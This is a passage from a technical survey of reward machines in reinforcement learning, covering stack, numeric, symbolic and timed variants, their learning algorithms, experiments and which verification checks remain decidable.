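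The third experiment uses a context-free reward machine. On a 3×3 grid, the agent has to end in the centre, and its moves must form a palindrome of even length. This is possible because a move against a wall counts as a move but leaves the agent in place. From the middle cell of the left column, for instance, "left, right, right, left" works: the agent bumps into the wall, crosses to the other side and comes back one cell. The stack automaton is nondeterministic, but the agent uses a special action to mark the middle of its sequence, which supplies the marker that a deterministic machine needs. The same action marks the end. Success gives a reward of 50, a mistake that makes the automaton reject gives a penalty of 5, and any other step gives a penalty of 1. With probability 0.01, the environment replaces the agent's action with the special one, which keeps the process proper.

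A neural-network version of recursive Q-learning converged to an optimal policy, while a standard deep Q-network failed to find a good one. This is little evidence of how lists of exit values compare with other ways of showing the stack to an agent, because the standard network was shown nothing about the stack. An agent that sees the top stack symbol would have been a more informative baseline.

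### Hierarchies without recursion

Reward machines can also call one another without recursion. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022), by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, lets a reward machine call others as subroutines, but no machine may call itself, even indirectly. For example, machines for serving breakfast and lunch could both call one for making coffee. Varricchione and colleagues explain that, because of this restriction, such hierarchies cannot express every task that a stack machine can.

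The call stack therefore has a maximum height, so only finitely many stacks can occur. Replacing every call with a copy of the called machine produces an ordinary finite reward machine, so the specification stays regular and all the checks for finite machines still apply.

An equivalent finite MDP can be much larger than the hierarchy. Hahn and colleagues give an example in which component 1 needs one correct action, and each later component needs one correct action of its own and calls its predecessor twice. Component n then requires 2ⁿ − 1 correct actions in a row, and the finite MDP needs at least that many states. With 20 components, a linear program for the best probability of reward would have to cover at least 1,048,575 states.

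## Numeric inputs with finite memory: numeric and symbolic reward machines

Counters and stacks give a machine unlimited memory, but many tasks only need a machine with finite memory that can read numbers, such as a distance, a robot's coordinates or the number of boxes left. Such a machine is as easy to check as an ordinary reward machine, as long as its guards (the conditions on its transitions) are simple. Checks that involve the environment also require the environment to have finitely many states.

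### Rewards for getting closer

Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Numeric Reward Machines*, work with the distance d between an agent on a grid and its current target. They compare three machines for visiting objects a, b and c in that order. All three have the same four states and move to the next state when d reaches 0. Only the rewards differ:

| Machine | Step that reduces d | Any other step | Reaching a or b | Reaching c |
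| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boolean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Numeric-Boolean | r | 0 | r | R |
| Numeric | −d | −d | 0 | 0 |

The numeric-Boolean machine takes as input only the two events "d fell" and "d = 0", not the distance itself, and a labelling function can compute both events from one environment step. The numeric machine outputs a function of the agent's position, which the general definition of reward machines allows. Both are therefore finite reward machines, and on a finite grid all five checks apply unchanged.

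Rewarding an agent for moving closer to a target can make never reaching it the best policy. Suppose two targets of the same type lie in opposite corners, so that every move brings the agent closer to one of them. An agent that wanders forever earns r at each step, for a discounted total of r/(1 − γ). The shortest path is the best policy only if r is below R(1 − γ), which is 0.1 for R = 1 and γ = 0.9. With a single target, an agent walking back and forth earns r only every second step, and the bound rises to R(1 − γ²)/γ, or about 0.21.

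For the numeric machine, Levina and colleagues prove that the best policy takes the shortest path when there is only one target. With several targets in sequence, their agents settled on worse policies until they raised the reward for the last object from 0 to 10,000 (for a, then b) or 100,000 (for all three). They leave the cause to future work, but it may be that an agent loses less by staying near a than by going on to b. An agent that paces back and forth beside a loses 2 and 1 on alternate steps, a discounted total of about 15 with γ = 0.9. When it touches a, the machine starts penalizing its distance to b instead. If b is 20 cells away, the agent loses about 101 on the walk there, so the best policy is to pace beside a forever.

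Value iteration on the product would have revealed this before training, since a 41×41 grid and three non-terminal states give only 5,043 pairs. Potential-based reward shaping with the distance as the potential would have avoided the problem.

The experiments used a 41×41 grid without obstacles, with one or two objects of each type and ten random maps for each layout. Both new machines led to faster learning than the Boolean machine with automatic reward shaping, but that shaping used only the machine's states and no distances, so the baseline had less information. Without obstacles, the grid distance also equals the number of steps to the target. In a maze, the same reward could lead the agent into a dead end.

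A hierarchical method, which learns a separate policy for each transition of the machine, learned longer routes when there were two objects of each type. On one map it went to the nearer object of type a, which was 20 steps away instead of 21, and took 40 steps to finish the task instead of 32.

### Unfolding a count of boxes

The follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025), uses a numeric variable to count unfinished subtasks. The machine's only input from this variable is whether it has fallen, reached its goal value or done neither. The variable can never rise. It must also be discrete and bounded, because otherwise the equivalent ordinary reward machine would need infinitely many states.

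In their running example, an agent has to take two boxes to a station, one at a time, and earns 1 when it has delivered both. The numeric machine needs only two working states, "fetch" and "carry", for any number of boxes. A learner cannot use it directly, because "fetch" covers both the first and the last box, and the estimates for the two situations would overwrite each other. A translation algorithm therefore unfolds it into an ordinary reward machine:

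| State | What the agent has to do | Boxes still to fetch | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | fetch either box | 1 and 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | carry box 1 to the station | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | carry box 2 to the station | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | fetch box 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | fetch box 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 6 | carry box 2 to the station | none | end, reward 1 |
| 7 | carry box 1 to the station | none | end, reward 1 |

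States 6 and 7 are interchangeable, since in both the agent only has to reach the station. The agenda machine of Levina and colleagues labels each state with the remaining subtasks, the current objective and the distance from the initial state, then merges states with the same label, which leaves six working states.

The unfolding here uses separate states for each order of collection, so it needs 531 working states for five boxes and 178,881 for eight. The agenda machine needs 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 2 for N boxes, which is 62 for five and 510 for eight. In the experiments, the ordinary machines ran out of memory with more than five boxes.

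Computing the reward alone takes far fewer states. A machine that stores only "fetch" or "carry" and the number of boxes left has 2N working states, or 16 for eight boxes. The extra states in the larger machine record *which* boxes are gone. The learner needs this information if the environment state shows only the agent's position, but not if it lists the remaining boxes.

Disappearing boxes also restrict counterfactual updates, which rely on the environment behaving the same way in every machine state. Once the agent has taken box 1, entering its old cell triggers no event, so a counterfactual update for the state "fetch box 1" would wrongly teach the agent that the cell is empty. The updates are valid only for machine states that the agent can still reach.

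### Coupled machines

Even with 510 states, the agent must learn 510 Q-tables. Levina and colleagues reduce this number with coupled machines, which split "fetch either box" into "fetch box 1" and "fetch box 2" and place the agent in both states at once. Each state has one subtask, and all states with the same subtask share a Q-table. For eight boxes the agent learns nine tables, one for each box and one for the station. Each step updates the tables of all open subtasks.

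A higher-level policy chooses the order of the subtasks. It stores the estimated number of steps left to the goal for every machine state, and the agent picks the open subtask with the lowest estimate. In the two-box example the estimates are 12 for box 1 and 10 for box 2, so it starts with box 2. The list of estimates still grows exponentially with the number of boxes, to 1,279 entries for eight boxes, but each entry is a single number.

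If each Q-table minimised only the length of its own subtask, the whole episode might be longer than necessary. QCoRM therefore reduces the reward for completing a subtask when the episode took longer than the best one so far. Levina and colleagues state a theorem that this preserves the optimality guarantee of tabular Q-learning.

The theorem seems too strong for tasks that repeat a subtask. For example, suppose a corridor has cells 0 to 6, with coffee machines at 0 and 5, a desk at 2 and an archive at 6. The agent starts at the desk and must fetch a coffee, visit the archive, return to the desk and fetch another coffee. The best route takes 10 steps, going right for the first coffee and left for the second. A shared table for "fetch a coffee" has only one best action at the desk, so the agent needs at least 11 steps. An ordinary reward machine would use separate tables for the two coffees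 and could find the shorter route.

The experiments report medians over ten runs of a million steps each:

- On 10×10 delivery grids with two to eight boxes, QCoRM found an optimal policy for both two and eight boxes. A hierarchical method was fastest with two boxes but failed with eight.
- In an office where the agent delivers coffee to two to six rooms in any order, QCoRM again learned faster than the methods with counterfactual updates.
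- In a continuous arena with moving balls, QCoRM converged fastest when the agent had to touch up to five balls. A version that paid 1 per subtask, whatever the episode length, settled on worse policies.
- The two-legged robot HalfCheetah had to reach several positions on a line. QCoRM was slower than counterfactual updates at first with three positions, but it was the only method that managed four.

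QCoRM's runtime grew linearly with the number of subtasks, while that of the methods with counterfactual updates grew exponentially.

*FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) compresses unordered tasks by putting quantifiers into the guards, such as "all yellow checkpoints" or "some blue checkpoint". For "all yellow checkpoints", the machine stores its observations since it entered the current state and moves on when it has seen every yellow checkpoint. If the list of checkpoints is fixed, this is still finite memory, because only the set of checkpoints seen matters. Levina and colleagues point out that this compactness has a drawback for the learner, because a single state for "all yellow checkpoints" gives the agent no guidance until it has seen them all.

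### Guards that read the raw state

All these designs still need a labelling function. The symbolic reward machines of Krug and Neider do not, because their guards are formulas about the environment state. A machine consists of a logic, a finite set of states including an initial state, transitions with guards, and a fixed reward for each state and guard. For a robot at coordinates (x, y) in an office, a guard might be 5 ≤ x < 6 ∧ 5 ≤ y < 6, which is true when the robot is in a particular room.

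Krug and Neider use linear real arithmetic, which allows linear equations and inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". They expect other logics to work too, as long as satisfiability (whether some input makes a formula true) and validity (whether every input does) are decidable. A formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable.

A well-formed machine must be deterministic and complete. It is deterministic if guards that lead from one state to different states are never true together, and complete if every input satisfies some guard in every state. Suppose a state has the guards x + y ≥ 10 and x < 4 ∧ y < 5. The second implies x + y < 9, so the guards cannot both be true, and the state is deterministic. But it is not complete, because the position (5, 1) satisfies neither guard.

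The published condition for determinism covers only transitions to *different* states, so two overlapping guards can lead to the same state with different rewards, making the reward ambiguous. Requiring that no two guards on transitions out of the same state overlap would remove this ambiguity.

These machines take real numbers as inputs but have no more memory than ordinary reward machines. Replacing each guard with a named event, and having a labelling function evaluate the formulas, gives an ordinary machine with the same states. These machines therefore still cannot express the strict letter task. In some ways the guards can do less than a labelling function, because they are evaluated only on the new environment state. They cannot test whether a distance has just fallen unless the state contains the previous distance. Storing a measurement for later comparison requires a register, as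 in the task monitors of the specification language SPECTRL, and measuring elapsed time requires a clock.

### Learning with a known machine, and learning the machine

QSRM, Krug and Neider's version of Q-learning, makes the same counterfactual updates as the algorithm for ordinary reward machines. The product of the environment and the machine has |S| · |Q| states, where S and Q are their respective state sets. If the product is finite, QSRM converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions for Q-learning.

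A second algorithm, LSRM, works out the machine from the rewards that the environment gives:

1. It starts with a machine that has one state and one self-loop, and trains a policy with QSRM.
2. When the environment's rewards in an episode differ from the machine's, it stores the episode as a counterexample.
3. It writes the question "does a machine with n states reproduce the rewards of all stored episodes?" as a logical formula and passes it to the solver Z3, starting with n = 1 and raising n until the answer is yes.
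4. It restarts QSRM with the new machine.

In the simpler setting, the user lists the possible guards. In the other, the user supplies only a template, such as a box with an unknown lower and upper bound for each coordinate, and the solver chooses the bounds. Two boxes might overlap, so LSRM defines each guard as "inside this box and satisfying none of the other templates", which guarantees that the machine is deterministic. If an input satisfies no guard, the algorithm adds a self-loop with reward 0.

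Krug and Neider prove that the learned machine eventually gives the same rewards as the true one on all trajectories that can occur, if every sequence of states keeps recurring and the available guards are expressive enough. The recurrence condition generally fails in a continuous environment, because an exact sequence of positions almost never occurs twice.

The main test environment is an office of 15 by 11 units, with either whole-number or continuous positions. In one task, the robot has to visit the left inner office, then the right one, then its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. In the other, it has to visit three corners in a fixed order. Krug and Neider scored each method by running its policy without exploration and dividing the average reward by the maximum.

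- Plain Q-learning scored low, and so did a deep Q-network that saw the last 100 states.
- In the discrete office, QSRM reached the maximum of 1, as did LSRM with either given guards or templates.
- In the continuous office, the deep-learning versions scored well but did not reach the maximum. The same held for a modified Mountain Car task, in which a car has to climb the right hill, come almost to rest in the valley and then climb the left one.

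QSRM and Q-learning with an ordinary reward machine perform the same updates, so they gave identical results from identical random seeds. This comparison therefore cannot show whether symbolic guards help an agent learn. The guards benefit the user, who does not have to write a labelling function, although with QSRM the user still has to write the formulas.

In the continuous office, LSRM with templates learned a machine with slightly wrong room boundaries, such as one at about x = 6.0005 instead of x = 6. Its rewards therefore differed from the true machine's at some positions, but the agent still did well.

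### Checking symbolic machines

The theory of symbolic automata, which have formulas as guards and accept or reject sequences, shows how to check such machines without an environment. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) calls a guard language effective if a computer can combine guards with "and", "or" and "not" and decide whether a guard is satisfiable. The alphabet may then be infinite.

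To find out whether any sequence of inputs earns the reward, one searches the machine's graph and makes one satisfiability query per transition, because a path may include a guard that no input satisfies. For a machine with n states and at most m transitions from each, *On the Complexity of Symbolic Finite-State Automata* (Fisman, Frenkel and Zilles, 2020) gives the total time as n · m times the time for one query. To decide inclusion, one runs two machines side by side and checks for each pair of transitions whether some input satisfies both guards. With four states and three transitions per state in each machine, this takes at most 16 · 9 = 144 queries. *Learning Regular Languages over Large Ordered Alphabets* (2015) also runs two machines side by side to test equivalence, and gives an example whose inputs are the real numbers from 0 up to 100.

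Such a check would find the misplaced edge in the learned office machine. The query "is some position inside the learned room but outside the true one?" would return a point such as x = 6.0002, y = 5.5.

The queries should also specify which inputs can occur. The guard 5.2 < x < 5.8 is satisfiable over the real numbers, but no cell satisfies it on a grid with whole-number positions. In the discrete office, LSRM's completeness step added transitions that the robot could never take because they required positions between cells.

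Once the environment comes in, the size of its state space matters:

| Check | Finite environment | Continuous environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finite product | at most \|S\| · \|Q\| pairs | infinitely many pairs |
| Earnable reward | graph search | undecidable in general |
| Best probability of reward | linear programming or value iteration | no general algorithm, even for approximation |
| Equivalence and inclusion, all conceivable inputs | satisfiability queries | satisfiability queries |
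| Equivalence and inclusion, only inputs that can occur | graph search | undecidable in general |
| Combination | pair the states and join the guards | the same |
| Counterfactual updates | one per machine state, with convergence | one per machine state, without a convergence guarantee |

The undecidable entries remain undecidable even if the environment is bounded and the machine has two states. Suppose the environment state consists of a line number and two numbers x and y between 0 and 1, and the only action executes one line of a two-counter program. The number x stores the first counter's value m as 2⁻ᵐ, so adding 1 to the counter halves x, subtracting 1 doubles x, and the counter is zero exactly when x = 1. The number y stores the other counter the same way. A machine that gives a reward when the line number is that of "halt" has a trivially satisfiable guard, but the agent can earn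 the reward only if the program halts.

The table also holds for numeric machines after unfolding, but the checks use simple comparisons of event sets instead of satisfiability queries. The delivery grids have 100 cells, so their product with an eight-box agenda machine has about 51,000 pairs, and all five checks are feasible. For the ball arena and the two-legged robot, only the checks in the right-hand column are feasible.

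### Guards over the whole trajectory

An earlier design with the same name supports almost none of these checks. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Zhou and Li, 2022) defines symbolic reward machines with finitely many states, but each guard maps the entire trajectory so far to true or false, and each reward maps the trajectory to a number.

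In their motivating task, an agent in a grid has to find a hidden key, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up an object. With an ordinary reward machine and hand-chosen rewards for these stages, agents made no progress in five million steps. Zhou and Li then added terms that count events, such as how often the agent has opened a door before finding the key, and agents did better with the same rewards.

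The designer can leave the reward values blank and constrain them, for example by requiring that two of them sum to at most 0. Such a constraint can stop an agent from accumulating reward by repeatedly doing and undoing an action. An algorithm then fills in the blanks by searching for values under which an expert's demonstrations score higher than the agent's own attempts.

In three grid tasks with ten demonstrations each, this method needed fewer steps than training on the original reward, which the agent receives only at the end. Two standard methods that learn a neural reward function from demonstrations had returns close to zero. A single demonstration was enough to reach an average return of 0.8 in two tasks and 0.7 in the third. Without constraints, the method failed on the two harder tasks, but constraints on the signs alone were sufficient. Rewards learned on small grids also sped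 up training on larger ones.

Experiments show that such machines can help an agent learn, but a designer can check very little about them in advance. For example, an environment might have one state and one action, with a guard that is true on a trajectory of length n when a given program halts within n steps. A computer can evaluate this guard on any trajectory, but some trajectory satisfies it if and only if the program halts. Whether the reward can be earned, the best probability of earning it, and equivalence and inclusion between machines are therefore all undecidable, even in the smallest possible environment.

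The product can still be defined, but each of its states contains the full history, so no state recurs within an episode and a Q-table is of little use. Counterfactual updates also serve no purpose, because the trajectory alone determines the machine state, and an imagined step that pairs the real trajectory with a different machine state cannot occur. Two machines can still run side by side to add up their rewards.

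Krug and Neider object that with reward functions this general, the machine is unnecessary. Zhou and Li acknowledge that their machines keep properties such as decidability only under stricter conditions. Many useful guards would probably meet such conditions. For example, if a guard only tests whether the agent has opened a door more than three times, a few extra states can replace the count, and the machine is finite again.

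## Clocks in timed reward machines

A symbolic reward machine can test where a robot is but not how long it has been there. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to reward machines to measure that time. A clock holds a real number with no upper limit, so the machine has infinitely many configurations, like a machine with a counter. But a transition can only compare a clock with a constant or reset it to zero, so all five checks remain available in a finite environment.

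### Guards, resets and waiting

A timed reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, Δᵤ, Δᵣ⟩ with a finite set of clocks, which all start at 0 and run at the same speed. U, u₀ and F have the same meaning as in an ordinary reward machine. The other two parts work as follows:

- Δᵤ lists the transitions. Each has a current state, a set of events, a guard, a set of clocks to reset and a next state. A guard is a conjunction of comparisons between a clock and a whole number, such as x ≤ 2. The machine is deterministic, so two guards for the same state and events are never true together.
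- Δᵣ gives each transition a one-off reward and each state a reward per unit of waiting time. Both may depend on the environment state.

The agent's actions become pairs (d, a), which mean "wait d time units, then do a". Doing a takes one more unit, so every clock advances by d + 1. The environment's state doesn't change during the wait, because the transition probabilities depend only on the state s and the action a. This model suits a taxi on an empty grid but not a robot crossing a busy road. Roy and colleagues study both whole-number and real-number clocks and waits.

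Suppose the agent in the three-cell building must bring the coffee to the office within 2 time units, while it is hot. The machine resets a clock x when the agent gets the coffee and gives a reward of 1 at the office if x ≤ 2. The two moves from the coffee to the office take exactly 2 units, so the agent succeeds if it does not wait. With the condition x < 2, no agent could earn the reward.

### Two trajectories

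In the paper's main example, the agent moves from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to s₃. It earns 5 on the way into s₁ and 10 on the way into s₃. Waiting costs 2 per unit in s₀, 1 in s₁ and 4 in s₂. Two agents both wait for 2 units in s₀, and then one waits for another unit in s₁ and the other in s₂. With whole-number time and a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are:

| Decision in | Wait in s₁ | Wait in s₂ |
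| --- | --- | --- |
| s₀ | 5 − 2 · (1 + 0.9) = 1.2 | 1.2 |
| s₁ | 0.9³ · (0 − 1) = −0.73 | 0 |
| s₂ | 0.9⁵ · 10 = 5.90 | 0.9⁴ · (10 − 4) = 3.94 |
| Total | about 6.4 | about 5.1 |

In real time, the cost builds up continuously during a wait, and the totals are about 6.6 and 5.5 (Roy and colleagues give 5.4 for the second).

Both agents arrive at time 6, but the definition discounts the reward of 10 from the moment each agent decides, before the wait, so it counts as 5.90 for one agent and 6.56 for the other. Waiting immediately before a rewarded action never reduces that action's reward, so a designer who wants prompt delivery must penalize waiting.

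### Finitely many classes of clock values

Let M be the largest constant in any guard. Two clock values above M continue to pass the same guards as time passes, because clocks only grow until they are reset. A reset sets both to 0. So the machine can treat all values above M as a single value, ∞. A counter does not allow this, because a machine can tell 500 from 501 by subtracting 1 five hundred times and checking for 0.

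With whole-number time, each clock thus has M + 2 values. The hot-coffee machine needs four (0, 1, 2 and ∞), and the product with the building has at most 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 configurations.

For real-valued clocks, Alur and Dill's theory of timed automata (1994) groups the values into regions. With one clock and M = 2, there are six:

- x = 0
- 0 < x < 1
- x = 1
- 1 < x < 2
- x = 2
- x > 2

Any two clock values in the same region satisfy the same guards and, as time passes, go through the same later regions in the same order. One clock has 2M + 2 regions.

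With two clocks, the order of the fractional parts matters too. If x = 1.2 and y = 0.5, then y reaches a whole number before x does. Two clocks with M = 2 have 6 × 6 = 36 combinations of single-clock regions. In four of these, both clocks lie strictly between whole numbers, and each of the four splits into three regions, depending on whether the fractional part of x is less than, equal to or greater than that of y. This gives 44 regions, and the number grows exponentially with the number of clocks.

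The product of a finite environment with the regions is finite, so a graph search determines whether the reward can be earned. Alur and Dill showed that the corresponding question for timed automata, without an environment, is PSPACE-complete. Linear programming on the same product gives the exact maximum probability of earning the reward, because the environment's probabilities do not depend on the clocks.

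Equivalence and inclusion also remain decidable, because we can run two deterministic machines side by side and combine their clocks. All clocks advance together, so the pair is another timed machine. Combining two counters, by contrast, made these checks undecidable. Combining clocks only increases the number of regions, and adding two timed rewards has the same effect.

Regions preserve whether an agent can earn a reward, but not the agent's discounted return. Clock values 0.1 and 0.9 lie in the same region, but waiting until 0.9 discounts the reward more. Learning in real time therefore requires something finer than regions.

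### Learning how long to wait

With whole-number time, Q-learning runs on a table q((s, u, v), (d, a)), where v lists the clock values. After a step that takes d + 1 units, the update discounts the next state's value by γ^(d+1). Because the table is finite, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions. An ordinary reward machine with (M + 2)ᵏ times as many states could replace a machine with k clocks if it could read the waiting times as events. Like bounded counters, clocks in this setting shorten the machine's description without shrinking the table.

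Roy and colleagues let the agent wait at most M time units at once. They prove that longer waits cannot help if waiting always earns a negative reward and the return from every decision onwards is positive. If a large penalty lies ahead, a longer wait may be better, because postponing the penalty reduces its discounted size.

When waits can be any real number, there may be no optimal policy. In one example with two moves, the first earns 5 if the agent has waited longer than 0, and the second earns 7 if the total wait is less than 1. A move at the wrong time loses 10, and each unit of waiting loses 1. With whole-number waits, the best return is about −3.7. With real-valued waits of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the returns are about 10.5, 11.0 and 11.1. The return approaches 11.3 as the wait shrinks, but never reaches it.

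One approach divides each time unit into κ equal steps and proceeds as before. With two clocks, M = 14 and steps of 0.2, each clock has 72 values, including ∞. The table then covers 5,184 pairs of clock values and 71 possible waits, compared with 256 pairs and 15 waits for steps of one time unit.

The corner-point abstraction uses the fact that the best waits tend to lie right next to whole numbers, as in the example. It pairs each region with a corner, a point with whole-number clock values on the region's edge. One clock with M = 2 has eight such pairs, because the regions 0 < x < 1 and 1 < x < 2 have two corners each. The agent chooses a whole number of units to wait, a shift into a neighbouring region, and a move. In the example it can choose "wait 0 units, then shift to just after 0", and the table gives this choice the full 11.3. The algorithm later turns the choice into a real wait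 such as 0.001.

For episodes of bounded length, Roy and colleagues prove that this method comes within any ε of the best return, but only "for some discounting factor". Their proof approximates the return by a linear function of the decision times, an approximation that works when the discount factor is close to 1.

The restriction seems unnecessary. Let tᵢ be the time of the i-th decision and let sᵢ = γ^tᵢ. The discounted return is linear in the sᵢ, and so is a timing constraint tᵢ − tⱼ ≤ c, which becomes sᵢ ≥ γᶜ · sⱼ. For every discount factor γ below 1, a linear function under such constraints is largest at a point where enough of them hold with equality to make every tᵢ a whole number.

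Counterfactual updates now vary the clock values and the wait as well as the machine state. To limit the number of updates, the algorithm considers only waits that satisfy some guard and clock values close to the real ones (typically less than 5 away). In the experiments, it kept the 15 updates with the highest rewards. This selection is harmless unless the rewards depend on the random outcome of the step. In that case, the learner updates on imagined steps mostly when they turn out well, and it overestimates their value.

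### Experiments with taxis and a frozen lake

The experiments use two standard grid worlds. In one, a taxi has to pick up and deliver a passenger. The other is a frozen lake with three goals and ten holes, where a move succeeds with probability 0.8. The reward machines set deadlines or require the agent to move slowly. Each result averages 10 runs of at most 300,000 steps.

| Task | Whole-number product | States visited | Corner-point product | States visited |
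| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi, 6 machine states | 51,000 | 1,050 | 1,402,500 | 3,148 |
| Taxi, 5 machine states | 127,500 | 910 | 23,358,000 | 2,990 |
| Lake, 4 machine states | 13,056 | 1,693 | 2,242,368 | 5,763 |
| Lake, 4 machine states, shorter times | 768 | 174 | 2,880 | 247 |

Learning took between 35 seconds and 6 minutes. Roy and colleagues say that few states were visited because most of the product is unreachable. They do not report how many states are reachable, though a graph search would have shown this.

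Counterfactual updates led to clearly higher returns and shorter episodes with both whole-number clocks and corner points. The corner-point method often did better than whole-number clocks on tasks that need long or precise waits. An ordinary reward machine did worse, but its agent had no waiting actions, so the comparison mostly shows that being able to wait is useful.

In another taxi task, the agent had to pick up the passenger after at least 12 time units, reach a green zone within the next 15, and reach the destination within 15 more. An agent that received a single reward at the end failed to learn the task reliably. It succeeded with a machine that had the same timing guards but also rewarded each stage.

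### Clocks that stop and clocks that add up

The region argument works for guards on the difference between two clocks, because the difference stays the same as time passes. It does not work for guards on their sum, which let real-valued clocks store counters.

Let clock z measure cycles of length 1, and let clock x store the number n by having the value 1 − 2⁻ⁿ at the start of each cycle. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8. The machine can then carry out a counter's operations:

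- To keep n, it resets x when x reaches 1. By the end of the cycle, x is back at its old value.
- To add 1, it resets a spare clock y at the moment when x + z = 1. If x starts at 3/4, this happens after 1/8 of a unit, and y ends the cycle at 7/8.
- To subtract 1, the agent guesses when to reset y. In the next cycle, the machine checks that x = 1 at the moment when y + z = 1.
- To test for zero, it checks whether x = 0 at the start of a cycle.

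The agent produces these moments by choosing how long to wait, and a wrong choice leads to a state without rewards. Four clocks, one for each counter plus y and z, are enough to simulate a two-counter program, so no algorithm can decide whether the agent can earn such a reward. If every action takes at least one unit of time, the cycles have to be longer, but the construction still works.

Stopping a clock has the same effect. Suppose x now stores n as 2⁻ⁿ and starts a cycle at 1/4. It reaches 1 after 3/4 of the cycle, resets, and runs for the remaining 1/4. A stopwatch that runs only during this last part of two successive cycles stops at 1/2, double the stored value, which subtracts 1 from n. To add 1, the machine guesses half the stored value and checks that doubling the guess gives the original value.

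With whole-number time, neither change causes any harm. Values above the largest constant are still indistinguishable, so the number of configurations remains finite.

### Machines that guess

A nondeterministic timed automaton accepts a sequence if some choice of moves leads to acceptance. Every nondeterministic finite automaton has an equivalent deterministic one, but some nondeterministic timed automata do not. Suppose a reward is due if two coffees arrive exactly 1 time unit apart. A nondeterministic machine needs only one clock, which it resets at the coffee it guesses to be the first of the pair. A deterministic machine has to time every coffee that arrived in the last time unit, and there may be more of these than it has clocks.

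*Undecidable Problems About Timed Automata* (2007) uses this kind of example to show that guessing machines are not closed under complement. Some guessing machine accepts the sequences with such a pair, but none accepts exactly the sequences without one. Deterministic machines are closed under complement, so we can check inclusion between them.

| Question | Deterministic | Guessing, one clock | Guessing, two or more clocks |
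| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does it accept any sequence? | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| Does it accept every sequence? | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| Does it accept everything that a given timed automaton does? | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| Does a deterministic equivalent exist? | always | undecidable | undecidable |

The last row comes from *Determinisability of register and timed automata* (2021), and the one-clock result on inclusion comes from *Verification for Timed Automata extended with Unbounded Discrete Data Structures* (2014). The one-clock column assumes no silent moves. With them, even whether a one-clock machine accepts every sequence is undecidable, according to *Determinisability of one-clock timed automata* (2020). Mixing clocks and counters can also make inclusion undecidable, for example between a deterministic machine with a simple counter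 and no clocks and a guessing machine with one clock.

The undecidable cases rely on arbitrarily many events within one unit of time. In Roy and colleagues' model, every action takes at least one unit, so at most M + 1 resets can have happened within the last M units, and older resets no longer matter. A deterministic machine with M + 1 clocks can therefore follow all the guesses at once, although it may need a very large number of states.

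### Metric temporal logic

Metric temporal logic, which Koymans introduced, extends linear temporal logic so that each operator can carry a time interval. F_[0,2] office means that the agent is at the office at some moment within 2 time units from now. φ U_I ψ means that ψ holds after some delay in the interval I, and φ holds until then. The hot-coffee task is written F(coffee ∧ F_[0,2] office).

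With whole-number time, the intervals are only abbreviations. For example, F_[0,2] office means the same as office ∨ X office ∨ X X office. A compiler can therefore turn every such formula, interpreted over finite sequences, into a finite reward machine, although large constants make the machine larger.

When time is real-valued, allowing single-point intervals makes satisfiability undecidable over infinite sequences. For example, G(a → F_[1,1] a) requires every a to be followed by another a exactly one time unit later. Formulas of this kind can copy any number of events from one unit into the next, and so can describe a computation with unlimited memory.

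Ouaknine and Worrell proved that satisfiability of metric temporal logic is decidable over finite sequences. A formula can force each event to have a copy, but it cannot look back to check that no extra events appear among the copies, so the copies are an unreliable memory. The running time still grows faster than a tower of exponentials whose height is the length of the formula.

Metric interval temporal logic avoids the problem by banning single-point intervals. Alur, Feder and Henzinger showed that its formulas compile into timed automata and that satisfiability is decidable in exponential space.

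### Learning from timed formulas

Xu and Topcu (2019), in *Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning*, use a fragment of this logic with bounded intervals and whole-number time. In one task, a robot on a 9×9 grid must reach a green region, stay there for 5 time units and then reach a yellow region, all within 40 time units. It does not know where the regions are. An algorithm infers a formula from successful and failed attempts, and the formula becomes a deterministic timed automaton with four states and two clocks. Each clock ranges from 0 to 40, so each environment state has 4 × 41 × 41 = 6,724 possible combinations of automaton state and clock values.

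Q-learning on the robot's last five states took 834,590 episodes on average to converge to an optimal policy. Using the automaton reduced this to 13,850, and starting the Q-table from values learned on a similar task reduced it further to 2,220. The five-state memory was a weak baseline, since five states give little information about a deadline 40 units away. Inferring the formula also required 10,000 episodes of data. An inferred formula with a much larger yellow region did not produce an optimal policy within two million episodes, so the method depends on an accurate formula.

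The second task required the robot to return to a blue region at least every 10 units. With the transferred values, the agent first exceeded a total reward of 1,000 after 610 episodes instead of 1,540, but both versions took about 6,000 episodes to converge.

*Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses whole-number time. On a 5×5 grid, the agent learned to visit cell a between steps 5 and 10 and then cell b between steps 15 and 20. On a 10×10 grid with later time windows and noisy observations of its position, it succeeded in about 90% of trials.

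The paper's formula for the small grid is G F_[5,10] a ∧ G F_[15,20] b. Under the paper's own definition, this requires a visit to a between 5 and 10 steps after *every* step, and a visit to b between 15 and 20 steps after every step. The agent would have to visit both a and b at least once every six steps forever, so an agent that performs the task as described violates the formula. An equivalence check between the formula and the automaton would have found this error. The automaton also has only one global clock, which the paper says may limit tasks with independent or overlapping time windows.

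*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) uses a related logic with inequalities over measured values in place of named events. It compiles each formula into a one-clock *alternating* timed automaton, which can split into several copies that must all succeed. For example, if a robot has to return to a target region within 1 unit whenever it leaves, each departure starts a new copy with its own clock. The machine's memory is a list of clock values, each with probabilities for the automaton's states. The agent observes this list and takes extra actions to make the automaton's nondeterministic choices.

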